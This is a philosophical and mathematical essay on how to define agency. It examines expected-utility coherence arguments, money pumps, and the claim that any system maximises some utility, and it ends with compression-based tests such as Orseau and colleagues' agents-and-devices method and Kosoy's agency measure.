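Many people prefer L2 to L1 because they don't want to give up a certain $2,400. They also prefer L3 to L4, because they might win nothing either way. But within each pair the last column is the same, so by independence it shouldn't affect the choice. Without that column, L1 is identical to L3, and L2 is identical to L4. No utility function can fit both preferences. If u($0) = 0, preferring L2 to L1 requires 0.34 u($2,400) > 0.33 u($2,500), and preferring L3 to L4 requires the reverse.

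People with these preferences are agents, since they have compared their options and can give reasons for both choices. A strict reading of the constitutive claim implies that they are not, so a defender of the claim has to loosen it.

One way to reconcile these preferences with independence is to redescribe the outcomes. If winning nothing after turning down a certain $2,400 brings a special regret, then the $0 in L1 is a different outcome from the $0 in L3, and the conflict disappears. This may be true of some people, but without limits on redescription nobody could violate the axioms, and everything would count as maximising something. John Broome proposes distinguishing two outcomes only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. This limit keeps the theory from being trivial, but it requires a standard of rationality beyond the axioms.

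Buchak prefers to say that agents approximately maximise expected utility. Someone who usually gets up at seven to run but sometimes sleeps through her alarm still prefers to exercise in the morning. On this view, we look for the set of preferences that satisfies the axioms and is closest to hers, and infer her beliefs and desires from it. If no such set is close, we can't interpret her as acting intentionally. This resembles Dennett's method of starting with perfect rationality and revising downwards. It works well for lapses but less well for the Allais choices, which many people make for a reason and would make again. Buchak has also developed a theory with weaker axioms that allow for the attitudes to risk behind those choices. If that theory is a better account of rationality, it is unclear why agency should depend on maximising expected utility in particular.

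Limits on a system's memory or reasoning might also excuse it. McGregor and colleagues consider policies that are optimal only among those a limited system could carry out. Suppose a forgetful driver needs the second of two identical exits and can never remember whether he has passed the first. If he always turns off, he takes the wrong exit, and if he never does, he misses both. His best policy is to toss a coin at each exit, which succeeds a quarter of the time. The coin-tossing alone might look irrational, but he is doing as well as his memory allows. Poor memory doesn't explain the Allais choices, though, because the chooser can see all the relevant information while choosing.

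Finally, maximisation could be an ideal that agents aim at. Buchak holds that to act is to aim at taking the means to one's ends, even if one fails or has never heard of expected utility. People with Allais preferences can then be agents who fall short of the ideal. I find this the most believable form of the constitutive claim, but it relies on the idea of aiming, which is much of what a definition of agency should explain.

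### Do money pumps force agents to obey the axioms?

Another argument for the axioms is that anyone who violates them can lose money for nothing. Suppose a man prefers less sugar in his coffee when he can't taste the difference. He can't tell one lump from two, or two from three, but he can tell one from three, and prefers three. He therefore prefers one lump to two, two to three, and three to one. If he starts with a one-lump coffee, a trader can swap it for a three-lump coffee, then swap that for a two-lump coffee, and then charge him a penny to get the one-lump coffee back.

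A man who knows which offers are coming can avoid this money pump. He sees that he would pay the penny at the last step, so he stops at C, which he prefers to A minus a penny. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) gives a version that works even with foresight, in which the trader asks for the penny first. If the man refuses to pay, the trader offers him B, and if he refuses that, C. He knows he would take C over A at the last step, so at the second he would take B, which he prefers to C. His first choice is therefore between B and A minus a penny. He prefers the latter, so he pays, although he could have kept both A and the penny by refusing every offer. Gustafsson gives money-pump arguments for completeness, transitivity and independence, but finds only something close to one for continuity.

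Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, objects to AI safety writers using such arguments to predict that advanced AI systems will maximise expected utility. The representation theorems don't mention exploitation, and money-pump arguments need further assumptions. Thornley focuses on completeness. Someone might have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album, and still have none if the egg came with an extra dollar. If she were indifferent, the extra dollar would make her prefer the egg, so her preferences are incomplete.

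A trader could try to get her to swap her egg for the album, and then to swap the album and a dollar for the egg. But she can protect herself by never choosing anything she likes less than an option she has already turned down. Having given up the egg, she refuses to end up with the egg and a dollar less, so she keeps the album. This policy never requires her to act against her preferences. Gustafsson's arguments for the other axioms assume completeness, so they don't apply to her either.

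Gustafsson and Thornley disagree about whether an agent's past should affect what she chooses now. Gustafsson assumes that a rational choice depends only on what can still happen, and argues against escaping money pumps by sticking to a plan. Thornley's policy breaks that rule. Thornley's side looks stronger as a prediction about what capable systems will do, since a system loses nothing by following the policy. A policy is dominated if another does better in some circumstances and worse in none. If preferences are already complete and transitive, the complete class theorem links avoiding dominated policies to maximising expected utility. *Let's look for coherence theorems* gives a precise version of the more general claim, which drops those assumptions about preferences, and proves it false.

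Neither side's arguments support the constitutive claim. A money pump works only on something that already makes choices, so nobody can run one on a stone. And a person torn between becoming a dancer and a doctor is an agent even if her preferences never become complete.

### From choices to preferences

To apply the theorems to a thermostat or a bacterium, an observer has to find its preferences but can see only its behavior. This isn't a problem for the many economists who define preference by choice. Ken Binmore, whom Harré (2021) quotes in *Information Theory for Agents in Artificial Intelligence, Psychology, and Economics*, holds that we attribute preferences to people based on what they choose, and that those preferences don't explain the choices.

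The philosopher Daniel Hausman objects that choices reveal preferences only to someone who knows the chooser's beliefs. The man standing under a tree was hard to interpret for the same reason, since inferring his desires required knowing his beliefs, and vice versa. McGregor and colleagues accept this argument, so their framework starts from behaviour and doesn't assume that an observer knows the system's preferences. The problem is worse for the thermostat. When it turns on the heater, we can say that it wants a warm room and believes heaters warm rooms, or that it wants a cold room and believes heaters cool them.

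Savage's theorem derives beliefs and utilities together, but this doesn't solve the problem. The theorem starts from preferences between acts, and an act is a list of what would happen in each state. To know which act the man under the tree has chosen, we need to know what he thinks will happen to him there if it rains.

Even a complete set of preferences doesn't determine what someone believes. Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, showed that preferences which maximise expected utility also fit degrees of belief that break the laws of probability. In a version that Elliott works through, we replace each probability p(E) with c(E) = 9p(E) + 1. The degrees of belief in rain and in no rain then add up to 11, although certainty is 10. If we also change the rule for valuing an act from Σ p(E)u to Σ (c(E)u − u), every act gets nine times its old value,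 so the preferences stay the same.

Elliott replies that this is the same psychology in different notation, much as a law of physics can be stated using an unusual scale for length. But he accepts that other alternatives differ in substance. Suppose a woman is indifferent between winning a prize if it rains and winning it if it stays dry. She may think rain and dry weather equally likely and value the prize equally in both. Or she may think rain 80% likely and value the prize four times as much in dry weather, since 0.8 × 1 = 0.2 × 4. Savage's probabilities are unique only because he assumes that the value of an outcome doesn't depend on the state in which it occurs. We could ask the woman how likely she thinks rain is, or see whether she packs an umbrella for someone else. For a thermostat, it is hard to say what further evidence would decide between two such descriptions.

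## Can every system be described as maximising some utility?

The two descriptions of the thermostat both gave it a recognisable goal, a warm room or a cold one. Expected-utility theory doesn't require goals to be recognisable. Take any system with a deterministic policy, meaning that it always gives the same output after the same history of inputs and outputs, and define a utility function over complete histories h:

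U(h) = 1 if every output in h is the one the system would have given at that point, and 0 otherwise.

The system gets a utility of 1 whatever inputs it receives. No policy can get more, and a policy that would respond differently to inputs that might occur gets less on average. So the system maximises expected utility, and we can say so without having learned anything about it.

A stone can be described as maximising utility if we treat the forces acting on it as inputs, its movements as outputs, and hovering as an output it could have produced. The utility function assigns 1 to histories in which the stone falls when unsupported and lies still when supported. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* extends the point to every object in the universe, since each one maximises a function that assigns 1 to the actual effects of its behaviour and 0 to any others. Dennett's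 lectern can also be described this way. His criterion excluded it, but the expected-utility theorems don't require a description to improve predictions.

In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, Shah gives the example of a robot that constantly twitches. Other examples are an agent that always picks the action whose name begins with "A" and one that follows a table of actions filled in at random. All three maximise some utility function, but none seems to have a goal. Shah was replying to people in AI safety who argue from theorems like those in the previous section that a highly intelligent system will pursue goals. Shah says the construction had appeared before, and Grace (2021) also credits the observation to earlier writers.

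Shah's version assigns one unit of utility to each step where the system does what its policy prescribes. This works if the process never ends. If it can end, a single deviation that prolongs it might add more units later than it loses, so it is safer to score the whole history at once.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem still restricts preferences despite this construction. Most of its axioms concern lotteries, and someone who observes only one history never sees the system choose between lotteries. Shah points out that in a world without chance, only the requirement that preferences be transitive remains. An observer can always satisfy it by ranking the history that happened above those that didn't.

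Ngo (2019), in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, shows that whether behaviour counts as coherent depends on what counts as an outcome. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had illustrated incoherent preferences with a traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco. But if outcomes are whole histories, the traveller may prefer histories that contain round trips and be willing to pay $150 for one.

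### Which policies are optimal for something?

McGregor, timorl and Virgo turned this informal point into a theorem. They represent a system's policy by a **transducer**, which consists of a probability distribution over the next output and a rule that takes that output and the input that follows it, and returns a new transducer for the system's later behaviour. For example, a thermostat that has just read "cold" is a transducer that heats next, and its next reading turns it into a new transducer. The definition refers to itself without ever reaching a simplest case. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) makes this rigorous with coinduction, a method for defining and reasoning about infinite structures.

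A **teleo-environment** is a transducer that takes the system's outputs as its inputs and returns a sensor reading and a success signal, which is ⊤ if success occurs on that step and ⊥ otherwise. The system receives only the sensor reading. A policy is optimal for a teleo-environment if no other policy gives a higher probability of at least one success. When the system's policy is optimal, McGregor and colleagues allow an observer to attribute the teleo-environment to the system as its beliefs and goal combined.

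Their theorem is that a policy is deterministic if and only if there is a teleo-environment for which it is *uniquely* optimal.

One direction of the proof constructs an environment in which any departure from the policy lowers the chance of success. For the thermostat, the environment sends "cold" or "warm" at random. On each step it produces success with probability ½ if every earlier output was the one the thermostat would have given, and with probability 0 otherwise. The thermostat therefore succeeds eventually with probability 1. A system that first departs from the thermostat's policy on the third step has only three chances, so it succeeds with probability 1 − (½)³ = 0.875. Any different policy does worse than the thermostat's because every finite sequence of readings might occur.

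The thermostat with the sticky switch, which heats with probability 0.95 after a "cold" reading, illustrates the other direction. On any step, its policy is a mixture of two others, one that heats and one that doesn't. If these succeed with probabilities S₁ and S₂, the mixture succeeds with probability 0.95 S₁ + 0.05 S₂. This weighted average can equal the maximum success probability only if S₁ and S₂ both do, so whenever a random policy is optimal, other policies are too.

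Random policies can therefore be optimal, but only where the random choice makes no difference. Suppose success occurs at dawn if the heater has suited every reading during the night. The thermostat with a reliable switch is optimal for that goal, and the one with the sticky switch isn't. An observer can still describe the sticky thermostat as optimal by using the "doom" environment that McGregor and colleagues define, in which success never occurs. Every policy there has the same success probability, 0, so every policy is optimal.

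Every system is optimal for some teleo-environment, so optimality is useless as a test for agents. If we require unique optimality instead, the stone and the reliable thermostat pass and the sticky thermostat fails, but only because the first two are deterministic and the third isn't. More observation wouldn't help, because the theorem already assumes that the observer knows the whole policy. Requiring the system's beliefs about its surroundings to be true wouldn't help either, because the construction can use the room's real behaviour to generate the readings and still define success as doing what the thermostat does. McGregor and colleagues call the result "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" and present it as a challenge to Orseau and colleagues' method of detecting agents. That method has to use something besides optimality to identify agents, and it does so by giving some descriptions more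 initial weight than others.

### Beliefs that depend on the goal

A more surprising result concerns how attributed beliefs change over time. Suppose a system's first step has a 0.9 probability of succeeding and leading to environment X. Otherwise it fails and leads to environment Y. To succeed on the second step, the system has to do A in X and B in Y, but its sensors can't distinguish X from Y.

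The optimal system does B, as if it were certain to be in Y, even though ordinary Bayesian reasoning gives X a probability of 0.9. The goal is to succeed at least once, and in X the first step has already succeeded. Doing A would add a second success in X and nothing in Y, so the probability of meeting the goal would stay at 0.9. Doing B adds a success in Y, which raises the probability to 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.

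McGregor and colleagues prove that this holds in general. Suppose a policy π is optimal for a teleo-environment ε, and the system then gives output a and receives reading s. Its policy from then on is optimal for what ε becomes after a, s and ⊥. An observer can therefore update the system's attributed beliefs by Bayes' rule, as long as the update also assumes that success has not yet occurred. They call this *value-laden filtering*, where "filtering" is an engineering term for updating beliefs about something that changes over time. The update makes this assumption without any evidence, and in the example the assumption is probably false. This does no harm, because if success has already occurred, nothing the system does now matters to its goal.

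An observer who dislikes this can change the attributed goal instead. Every teleo-environment has a truncated version in which success can occur at most once and every policy has the same overall chance of succeeding as before. Ordinary Bayesian updating works in the truncated example. The system believes it is probably in X, but it now has nothing to gain in X, so it does B. The same behaviour fits both a system that is sure it is in Y and one that thinks X is nine times as likely as Y.

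### The absent-minded driver

McGregor and colleagues point out that a random policy can be uniquely best among those that a limited system could carry out. The forgetful driver in the last section was an example, but he gained only from the second exit. In the usual version of the puzzle, which goes back to Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein (1997), turning off at the first exit is worth 0, turning off at the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. All he can choose is a probability p of driving on at any exit he meets. His expected payoff is

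(1 − p) × 0 + p(1 − p) × 4 + p² × 1 = 4p − 3p².

The slope of this curve is 4 − 6p, so the payoff peaks at 4/3 when p = 2/3. Always driving on gives 1 and always turning off gives 0, so the driver who randomises with this probability does better than any deterministic driver with the same memory. If we divide the payoffs by 4 and treat them as chances of success, the puzzle fits McGregor and colleagues' framework.

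The driver's beliefs are harder to describe. Once he has passed the first exit, turning off at the next would get him 4, while his policy gets him (1/3) × 4 + (2/3) × 1 = 2 on average. Although his policy was best for the whole journey, it isn't best for what remains, so an observer can't attribute to him a belief that updates by value-laden filtering as he drives.

Limited memory, rather than randomness, can make a system that was optimal at the start suboptimal later. The smallest interesting version of an example from McGregor and colleagues has two signals and a machine with two memory states. The machine must first give a third output, one that matches neither signal, and from then on repeat whichever signal it last received. It would need three memory states to produce all three outputs reliably. The best two-state machine opens correctly but then gives the opening output again whenever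 it should repeat the second signal. A different two-state machine could do the copying after the opening perfectly, but this one keeps making the same error. McGregor and colleagues prove that value-laden filtering does work for any class of policies that is closed under splicing, which means that a system may follow one policy in the class and switch to another after a particular history. Memory limits break this condition because the system would have to remember whether that history had occurred.

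### Testing what happens inside

So far the observer has looked only at behaviour. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021) proposed a stricter test for systems whose internal states are known. An observer assigns to each internal state a belief, in the form of a probability distribution over some hidden state of the world. The interpretation is consistent if, whenever an input moves the system from one internal state to another, the new state's belief is what Bayes' rule yields from the old belief and that input. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* adds actions and goals. Write ψ(h|m) for the probability that internal state m assigns to hidden state h, ω(m) for the system's output in state m, and κ(h′, i | h, a) for the assumed probability that output a in hidden state h leads to hidden state h′ and input i. If input i takes the system from m to m′, then the test requires

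ψ(h′|m′) = Σ κ(h′, i | h, ω(m)) ψ(h|m) / Σ κ(h″, i | h, ω(m)) ψ(h|m),

where the upper sum runs over h and the lower one over h and h″. It also requires ω(m) to be the output that an optimal policy for the decision problem selects, given the belief ψ(m). Optimal here means earning the highest expected total of discounted rewards.

Take a thermostat with two internal states, C after a "cold" reading and W after a "warm" one, which heats only in C. Suppose, as before, that the room is cold or warm at random on each step and that the sensor is right 90% of the time. After a "cold" reading, the probability that the room is cold is (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9, whatever state the thermostat was in before. Let C therefore stand for a 90% belief that the room is cold, and W for a 10% belief. If the reward is 1 for heating a cold room or leaving a warm one unheated, and 0 otherwise,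 then heating in C has an expected reward of 0.9, against 0.1 for not heating, and in W the numbers are reversed. The thermostat passes the test, because its outputs don't affect later temperatures and so the best output on each step is also the best in the long run.

Suppose the room keeps its temperature from one step to the next with probability 0.8. A good reasoner should be more confident that the room is cold after two "cold" readings in a row than after a "warm" and then a "cold". A "cold" reading should raise a 90% belief that the room is cold to 96%, but a 10% belief to only 76%. The thermostat ends up in C both times, and C can't stand for both beliefs. No other choice of numbers for C and W makes the updates consistent, so the thermostat can't be interpreted as tracking this room's temperature, even though heating after a "cold" reading is still sensible.

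*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* analyses a more demanding example, a machine based on a decision problem that Edward Sondik published in 1978. The machine's internal state is a number m between 0 and 1, interpreted as the probability that the hidden state is 1 rather than 2. At m = 0 the machine gives output 1, after which the two hidden states are equally likely. Input 1 then has probability 1/5 in hidden state 1 and 3/5 in hidden state 2, so if the machine receives input 1, Bayes' rule gives hidden state 1 a probability of 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.25. The machine's own update formula for this case, 15/(6m + 20) − 1/2, also gives 0.25.

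The test can be hard to pass for a given decision problem, but it is easy again, at least for deterministic machines, if the observer may choose any decision problem. The observer can take the hidden state to be an imaginary copy of the machine's internal state, which changes in response to inputs exactly as the machine does. Each internal state stands for certainty that the copy is in the same state, and the reward is 1 for the output the machine gives in that state and 0 for any other. Every update then agrees with Bayes' rule and every output is optimal. Block's machine full of stored conversations would pass in this way.

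Some random machines do fail the stricter test. If the same input can lead from one state to either of two others, both have to stand for the same belief, and the machine has to give the same output in both. A machine that chooses its outputs by an internal coin toss, whatever input it gets, can't satisfy this. So the stricter test also favours determinism, unless the observer limits the decision problems. A system that only approximates Bayes' rule when it updates its beliefs, as most animals probably do, fails for the problem it appears to be solving.

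Even a machine that passes with a sensible decision problem passes with many others. If we assume the thermostat's sensor is right 70% of the time instead of 90%, heating after a "cold" reading is still the best output. We can also describe the thermostat as taking a "cold" reading as evidence of a warm room and wanting to heat warm rooms. The test can't exclude this description because it requires the beliefs and goals to be consistent with each other and with the machine's workings, but not with the real room.

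### What the repairs cost

In all these results, the observer is free to choose any utility function, teleo-environment or decision problem. A definition of agency that excludes stones and twitching robots has to restrict that choice.

One option is to limit what utility depends on. *A simple toy coherence theorem* assigns values only to the state of the world at a fixed final time. If a biologist decides in advance that a bacterium's utility depends only on its energy reserves, experiments could refute the claim that the bacterium maximises utility. But Ngo shows that restricting utility to states excludes ordinary goals. Someone may want to write a book that at least one person reads every year for the next thousand years, and there may never be a reliable record of whether that happened. Similarly, a musician who wants to play a whole song isn't satisfied with playing the last note and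 falsely remembering the rest.

Even under this restriction, the traveller need not be incoherent. She returns to San Francisco slightly older and with memories of the trip, so she has not paid to get back to the same state. Calling her incoherent requires a judgement that these differences don't matter, and Ngo concludes that it is better to use an openly subjective notion of goal-directedness. (Ngo later lost confidence in the exact definitions behind this argument, though not in its broad thrust.) One could reply that evolution and machine training both select systems for the outcomes they bring about, so we should expect their utilities to depend on outcomes. That is a good reason for the restriction where it applies, but it comes from the system's history and not from the fact that it maximises something. Measures of goal-directedness that score a system on chosen variables also require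 a judgement about which differences matter.

Another option is to penalise complicated goals. The trivial utility function has the system's whole policy written into it, so stating the goal takes about as many bits as stating the policy. Shah expects a system that maximises an explicitly represented utility function to be goal-directed most of the time, because such a function has to be fairly simple. Simplicity isn't enough, though, since "twitch as much as possible" is a very short goal. We also have to compare the description that uses a goal with the best one that doesn't, as Orseau and colleagues do, and the result then depends on the language in which we measure length. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts a dependence of this kind, arguing only that if it is a good idea for you to model something as an expected-utility maximiser, its behaviour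 will seem goal-directed, "at least to you".

The remaining option is to take the reasoner's limits into account, as McGregor and colleagues suggest. This would explain why we don't credit people with goals they couldn't keep in mind, and it lets a random policy like the driver's count as the best way to pursue a goal. But the beliefs we attribute to the system may then no longer update in any recognisable way. Whether a policy counts as optimal also depends on the class of policies it is compared with. If that class contains only the system's own policy, that policy is optimal for every goal.

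## Is an agent a system whose behaviour is shorter to describe by its goal?

A penalty on complicated goals helps only if we can compare a description that uses a goal with one that doesn't. *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991), which defends the reality of beliefs, gives a standard for such comparisons. On Dennett's account, a pattern exists in data if some description of the data is shorter than a list of every item, whether or not anyone finds that description.

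Dennett's example is a picture of 900 dots in ten rows of 90. Each row alternates ten black dots with ten white ones, starting with black, which makes five black bars. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. Dennett printed six versions with different amounts of random noise, from 1% of the dots to 50%. The cleanest version can be sent by describing the bars and listing the exceptions. Nine exceptions at about ten bits each take about 90 bits, and the bars take a few more. With 50% noise, describing the bars no longer saves any bits.

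The bars are still easy to see in the versions with 25% noise, but a list of the 225 exceptions would take about 2,200 bits, far more than the picture itself. The bars are a real pattern because a shorter code exists. If each dot departs from the bars with probability 0.25, an ideal code needs 0.81 bits per dot, or 730 bits in all. A test for goals in imperfect behaviour also needs a code that gives errors a probability instead of listing them.

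Dennett argues that a sender can't beat every code by naming a picture "F" and sending that one letter, because the receiver needs a system that works for any picture. Naming every possible picture of 900 dots takes names of 900 bits. The utility function that rewards a system for doing whatever it does fails for the same reason, since it only names the system's policy.

Dennett also argued that two different patterns can be real in the same data. Jones bets on the next dot using only the bars, and expects to be wrong a third of the time. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, so he uses a longer description and is wrong only 5% of the time. Both get rich, and Jones does less work. Dennett then imagines that the two men interpret a woman called Ella, agreeing about most of her beliefs and desires but making opposite predictions about an important decision. Even her decision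 need not show which of them described her real beliefs, since both expect some errors and both may do well over the long run.

Dennett's most dramatic example is a chess computer built inside the Game of Life, which might cover 10¹³ cells. Someone who recognises it can predict its moves by looking for good chess moves, instead of calculating trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps. Dennett calls the compression "stupendous", but much of it saves computation rather than shortening the description. The rule of the Game of Life takes only a few lines to state, and together with the starting grid it determines everything that follows.

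### The agents-and-devices test

Orseau and colleagues turned Dennett's question into a calculation. They call a system a device when we describe it directly by its input-output rule, and an agent when we describe it by the function it optimises. They leave out the design stance.

"Agents and Devices" predicts that a falling stone will be classified as a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why it follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "heat when the room is colder than the setting" and "keep the room near the setting" are about equally simple. The paper's clearest example of an agent is a neural network from AlphaGo, DeepMind's go-playing program, that chooses strong moves without searching ahead. A mechanical description of the network would be mostly a huge list of weights, whereas "it wants to win at go" takes a few words.

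The test takes a record of inputs x and outputs y and works as follows:

1. Choose a set of devices. Each device d gives the outputs a probability d(y | x) and has an initial weight w_d. The device mixture is M_d = Σ w_d d(y | x).
2. Choose a set of utility functions. For each one, u, work out the best actions at every step, given the environment.
3. Allow for mistakes. An agent with error rate ε takes one of the best actions with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε. Average over all error rates from 0 to 1 to get π_u(y | x).
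4. Combine the goals into an agent mixture, M_g = Σ w_u π_u(y | x).
5. Give the two mixtures equal initial weight and apply Bayes' rule, so that P(agent) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

This calculation combines all three families of definition. It addresses Dennett's question of whether treating the system as rational predicts its behaviour better than an alternative does. The hypothesis that the system maximises expected utility, apart from its mistakes, comes from decision theory. The score comes from information theory, because −log M is the length of an ideal code for the record, so the more probable hypothesis also gives the shorter description.

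McGregor and colleagues suspect that it is rarely if ever useful to explain a real agent by a belief that it must act exactly as it does. Orseau and colleagues' test gives such an explanation little initial weight, because a vast number of goals could each be tailored to a single policy, and each can have only a tiny share of the weight. The test also includes an error rate, so a system with a sticky switch can count as pursuing a goal imperfectly.

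### Six paths through a grid

Orseau and colleagues tried the test on a triangle that moves up, down, left or right through a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The agent mixture contains four goals, one for each balloon. A device's next move depends only on its last move and on what is in front of it (a wall, an empty cell or one of the four balloons). This gives 24 contexts and about 3 × 10¹⁴ deterministic rules. The device mixture also includes devices that act randomly in some or all contexts.

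Suppose a device meets one context six times and makes the same move each time. The device mixture starts with every way of dividing probability among the four moves equally likely, so it gives this record a probability of 1/84, which is a description length of ln 84 = 4.4 nats. Guessing the moves at random would take 8.3 nats. A tight circle repeats four such contexts, so 24 steps of it take 17.7 nats, close to the 18.01 that the paper reports for 25 steps of circling. For the agent mixture, suppose there is one best move at each of 30 steps and the triangle always takes it. The probability of this record, averaged over error rates, is 1/31, which is 3.4 nats. Not knowing which balloon the triangle wants adds at most 1.4 nats. Guessing all 30 moves at random would take 41.6 nats.

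The scores below are negative log-likelihoods in nats, so lower is better.

| Behaviour | Device | Agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device, by 19.5 |
| Direct route to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent, by 6.9 |
| Poor route to a balloon | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent, by 11.5 |
| Following walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device, by 25.5 |
| Switching goals | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent, by 34.2 |
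| Random moves | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device, by 2.5 |

To turn a pair of scores into a probability, take the direct route. The difference is 18.16 − 11.31 = 6.85 nats, so the odds in favour of an agent are e^6.85, or about 940 to 1, and P(agent) is 0.999. (The paper prints a gap of 17.24 for wall-following, but its own likelihoods give 25.46. The verdict is the same.)

The poor route took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough, yet it is stronger evidence of an agent than the direct route. It is hard to explain even a clumsy approach to a hard-to-reach balloon as a series of reactions to the cell in front, and a longer record contains more behaviour to explain. P(agent) therefore measures how much evidence the observer has of an agent, not how well the system pursues its goal.

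The test gives a probability of 0.92 that the random moves came from a device. But encoding the 100 moves as equally likely choices among four options takes only 100 × ln 4 = 138.6 nats, which is less than either mixture needs, so by Dennett's standard neither mixture captures a real pattern. The test cannot reach that conclusion because it assumes that every record comes from one mixture or the other.

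The verdict on wall-following is also open to doubt because the only goals in the agent mixture were the balloons. Orseau and colleagues mention that someone might say the triangle "wants to avoid walls", and they think this description is less appealing than the simple rule of turning right at a wall. The rule may well be the better description, but the experiment didn't compare the two. Similarly, the circling triangle scored badly as an agent partly because no available goal rewarded circling. McGregor and colleagues point out that the method assumes we already have well-defined classes of agents and non-agents.

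The result depends on which agents and devices the classes include, most clearly in the goal-switching trial, where the triangle heads for one balloon and turns towards another before reaching it. If an agent must keep one goal throughout, its score of 92.14 is worse than the device's, and the probability of an agent is about one in a trillion. Orseau and colleagues then let agents change their goal with probability 1/(t + 1) at step t. For the same moves, the agent's score improves to 30.30 and the probability of a device falls below one in a trillion.

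Letting agents change their minds is reasonable, since people do. The test also penalises each change, so an agent that switched at every step would gain little. But a researcher who had not thought of allowing such changes would have reached the opposite conclusion with great confidence. Orseau and colleagues leave open how well the test matches human judgements. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) notes that they tried it only in small grid worlds, and attempts experiments in more complex ones.

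### When a device contains a planner

A table of 24 contexts can't hold a map, so the devices in the grid couldn't plan a route. Orseau and colleagues also describe an ideal version of the test without this restriction. Its devices are all the programs that some computer could run, and a program of ℓ bits has weight 2^(−ℓ). This is a variant of a scheme that Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. It learns very well, because if some program of ℓ bits predicts a system, the weighted mixture of programs encodes the system's behaviour in at most ℓ more bits than that program does.

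Unfortunately, one of these programs is an interpreter for agents. Given a goal, it works out the best action and outputs it. If the interpreter takes c bits, then any agent whose goal takes ℓ(u) bits is also a device of about ℓ(u) + c bits. Up to small corrections, it follows that

−log₂ M_d ≤ −log₂ M_g + c.

The odds in favour of an agent can't exceed 2^c, however long anyone watches. If c is 1,000 bits, this limit hardly matters, because the odds can still become extremely high. But c depends on the programming language. In a language with a built-in planner, c might be 3 bits, and then P(agent) could never exceed 8/9, even for a chess grandmaster.

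The choice of description language changes description lengths by at most a fixed amount, a result called the invariance theorem. Computer scientists often ignore this constant because its effect fades as the data grow. Here the constant is the entire advantage that the agent description can have, so ignoring it would mean ignoring what we want to measure.

Orseau and colleagues suggest replacing Solomonoff's weights with Jürgen Schmidhuber's "speed prior", which also penalises programs for their running time. An interpreter that searches through possible futures at every step then incurs a large penalty, so the device description of a good planner no longer scores almost as well as the agent description.

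This creates the opposite problem, because the agent mixture isn't penalised for planning. The test solves for the best actions before it scores anything. If only devices are penalised for computation, an ordinary device can score better when described as an agent with a tailored goal, and everything may start to look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues propose penalising agents as well, for example by weighting a goal of ℓ(u) bits by 2^(−2ℓ(u)) instead of 2^(−ℓ(u)). A device that takes 100 bits to describe would then incur a penalty of about 200 bits when rewritten as a goal, so the agent description would score better only if the device's computation penalty were more than another 100 bits. The paper offers this as one possible correction and gives no reason why the factor should be 2 rather than 1.5 or 3.

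If we count the computation needed to find a good move for both descriptions, or for neither, the device with an interpreter again needs only c bits more than the agent. The agent description has a large advantage only for an observer who can already plan and doesn't count the computation this takes. People are in that position when they predict each other, and Orseau and colleagues allow for a prior that reflects the observer's knowledge and computing power. With such a prior, though, a system may be an agent for one observer and a device for another.

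### Too few options, and lucky fits

Kenton and colleagues raise two objections to defining agents by compression. One is that an agent may have very little to decide. If it makes a single choice between two options, its behaviour takes one bit to state, and describing its goal instead can't shorten that by much.

A system that reads one of two signals and gives one of two outputs has only four deterministic policies. If the device mixture gives each policy a weight of ¼, it gives the true policy's outputs a probability of at least ¼, and no agent hypothesis can give them a probability above 1. The odds in favour of an agent are therefore at most 4 to 1, and P(agent) is at most 0.8, however long the system is observed. The same limit applies to a person who can only press one of two buttons, although nobody doubts that she is an agent. If the method is a test for agency, the limit can be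 explained by the lack of evidence in such a narrow record, but that explanation doesn't work if the method is a definition of agency.

The other objection is that a compression test uses only what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is optimal for reducing the flow of water. Kenton and colleagues argue that the test may therefore classify the rock as an agent.

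The rock's movements don't pass the test, because "it stays where it is" is at least as short as "it wants to stop the water". Its shape might pass, because specifying every bump takes many bits, and "whatever shape best seals this pipe" could replace most of them. The chance that a random shape allows a saving of k bits is only about 2^(−k), so a saving of 50 bits is excellent evidence that something fitted the rock to the pipe. But a plumber or running water could have done that, and in neither case would the rock be an agent. Kenton and colleagues instead ask whether a system would have behaved differently if its actions had had different effects. The rock fails this test, because its shape would be the same if the pipe were wider.

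### How hard is the goal to achieve?

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, proposes a score that doesn't require a separate class of devices. It appears in *The learning theoretic agenda status 2023* under the name "algorithmic descriptive agency measure". Write K for the number of bits in the shortest program that produces something. The score of a policy π is

g(π) = max over U and M of [ min K(π′) − K(U, M) ],

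where U is a utility function, M determines the system's initial beliefs, and the minimum runs over all policies π′ that achieve at least as much expected utility as π. (Strictly, the maximum is a supremum, a value that the candidates may approach without reaching.) In other words, we look for a goal and a set of beliefs that are short to state but that only long programs can serve as well as π does.

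Suppose a goal and the beliefs that go with it take 50 bits to state. If no program shorter than 1,000 bits does as well as π, then π scores at least 950. If a 60-bit program does as well, this goal contributes only 10.

The troublesome cases from the last section all get low scores. A utility function that rewards exactly what π does takes about K(π) bits to state, and π itself is a program of K(π) bits that achieves it, so the difference is about zero. A constantly twitching robot has a simple goal, but a very short program achieves it. A table of random actions takes many bits to describe, but it usually doesn't serve any simple goal especially well.

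Changing the programming language also changes the score by at most a constant. The score can grow as large as K(π), so the constant matters less for high scores than it did in the agents-and-devices test.

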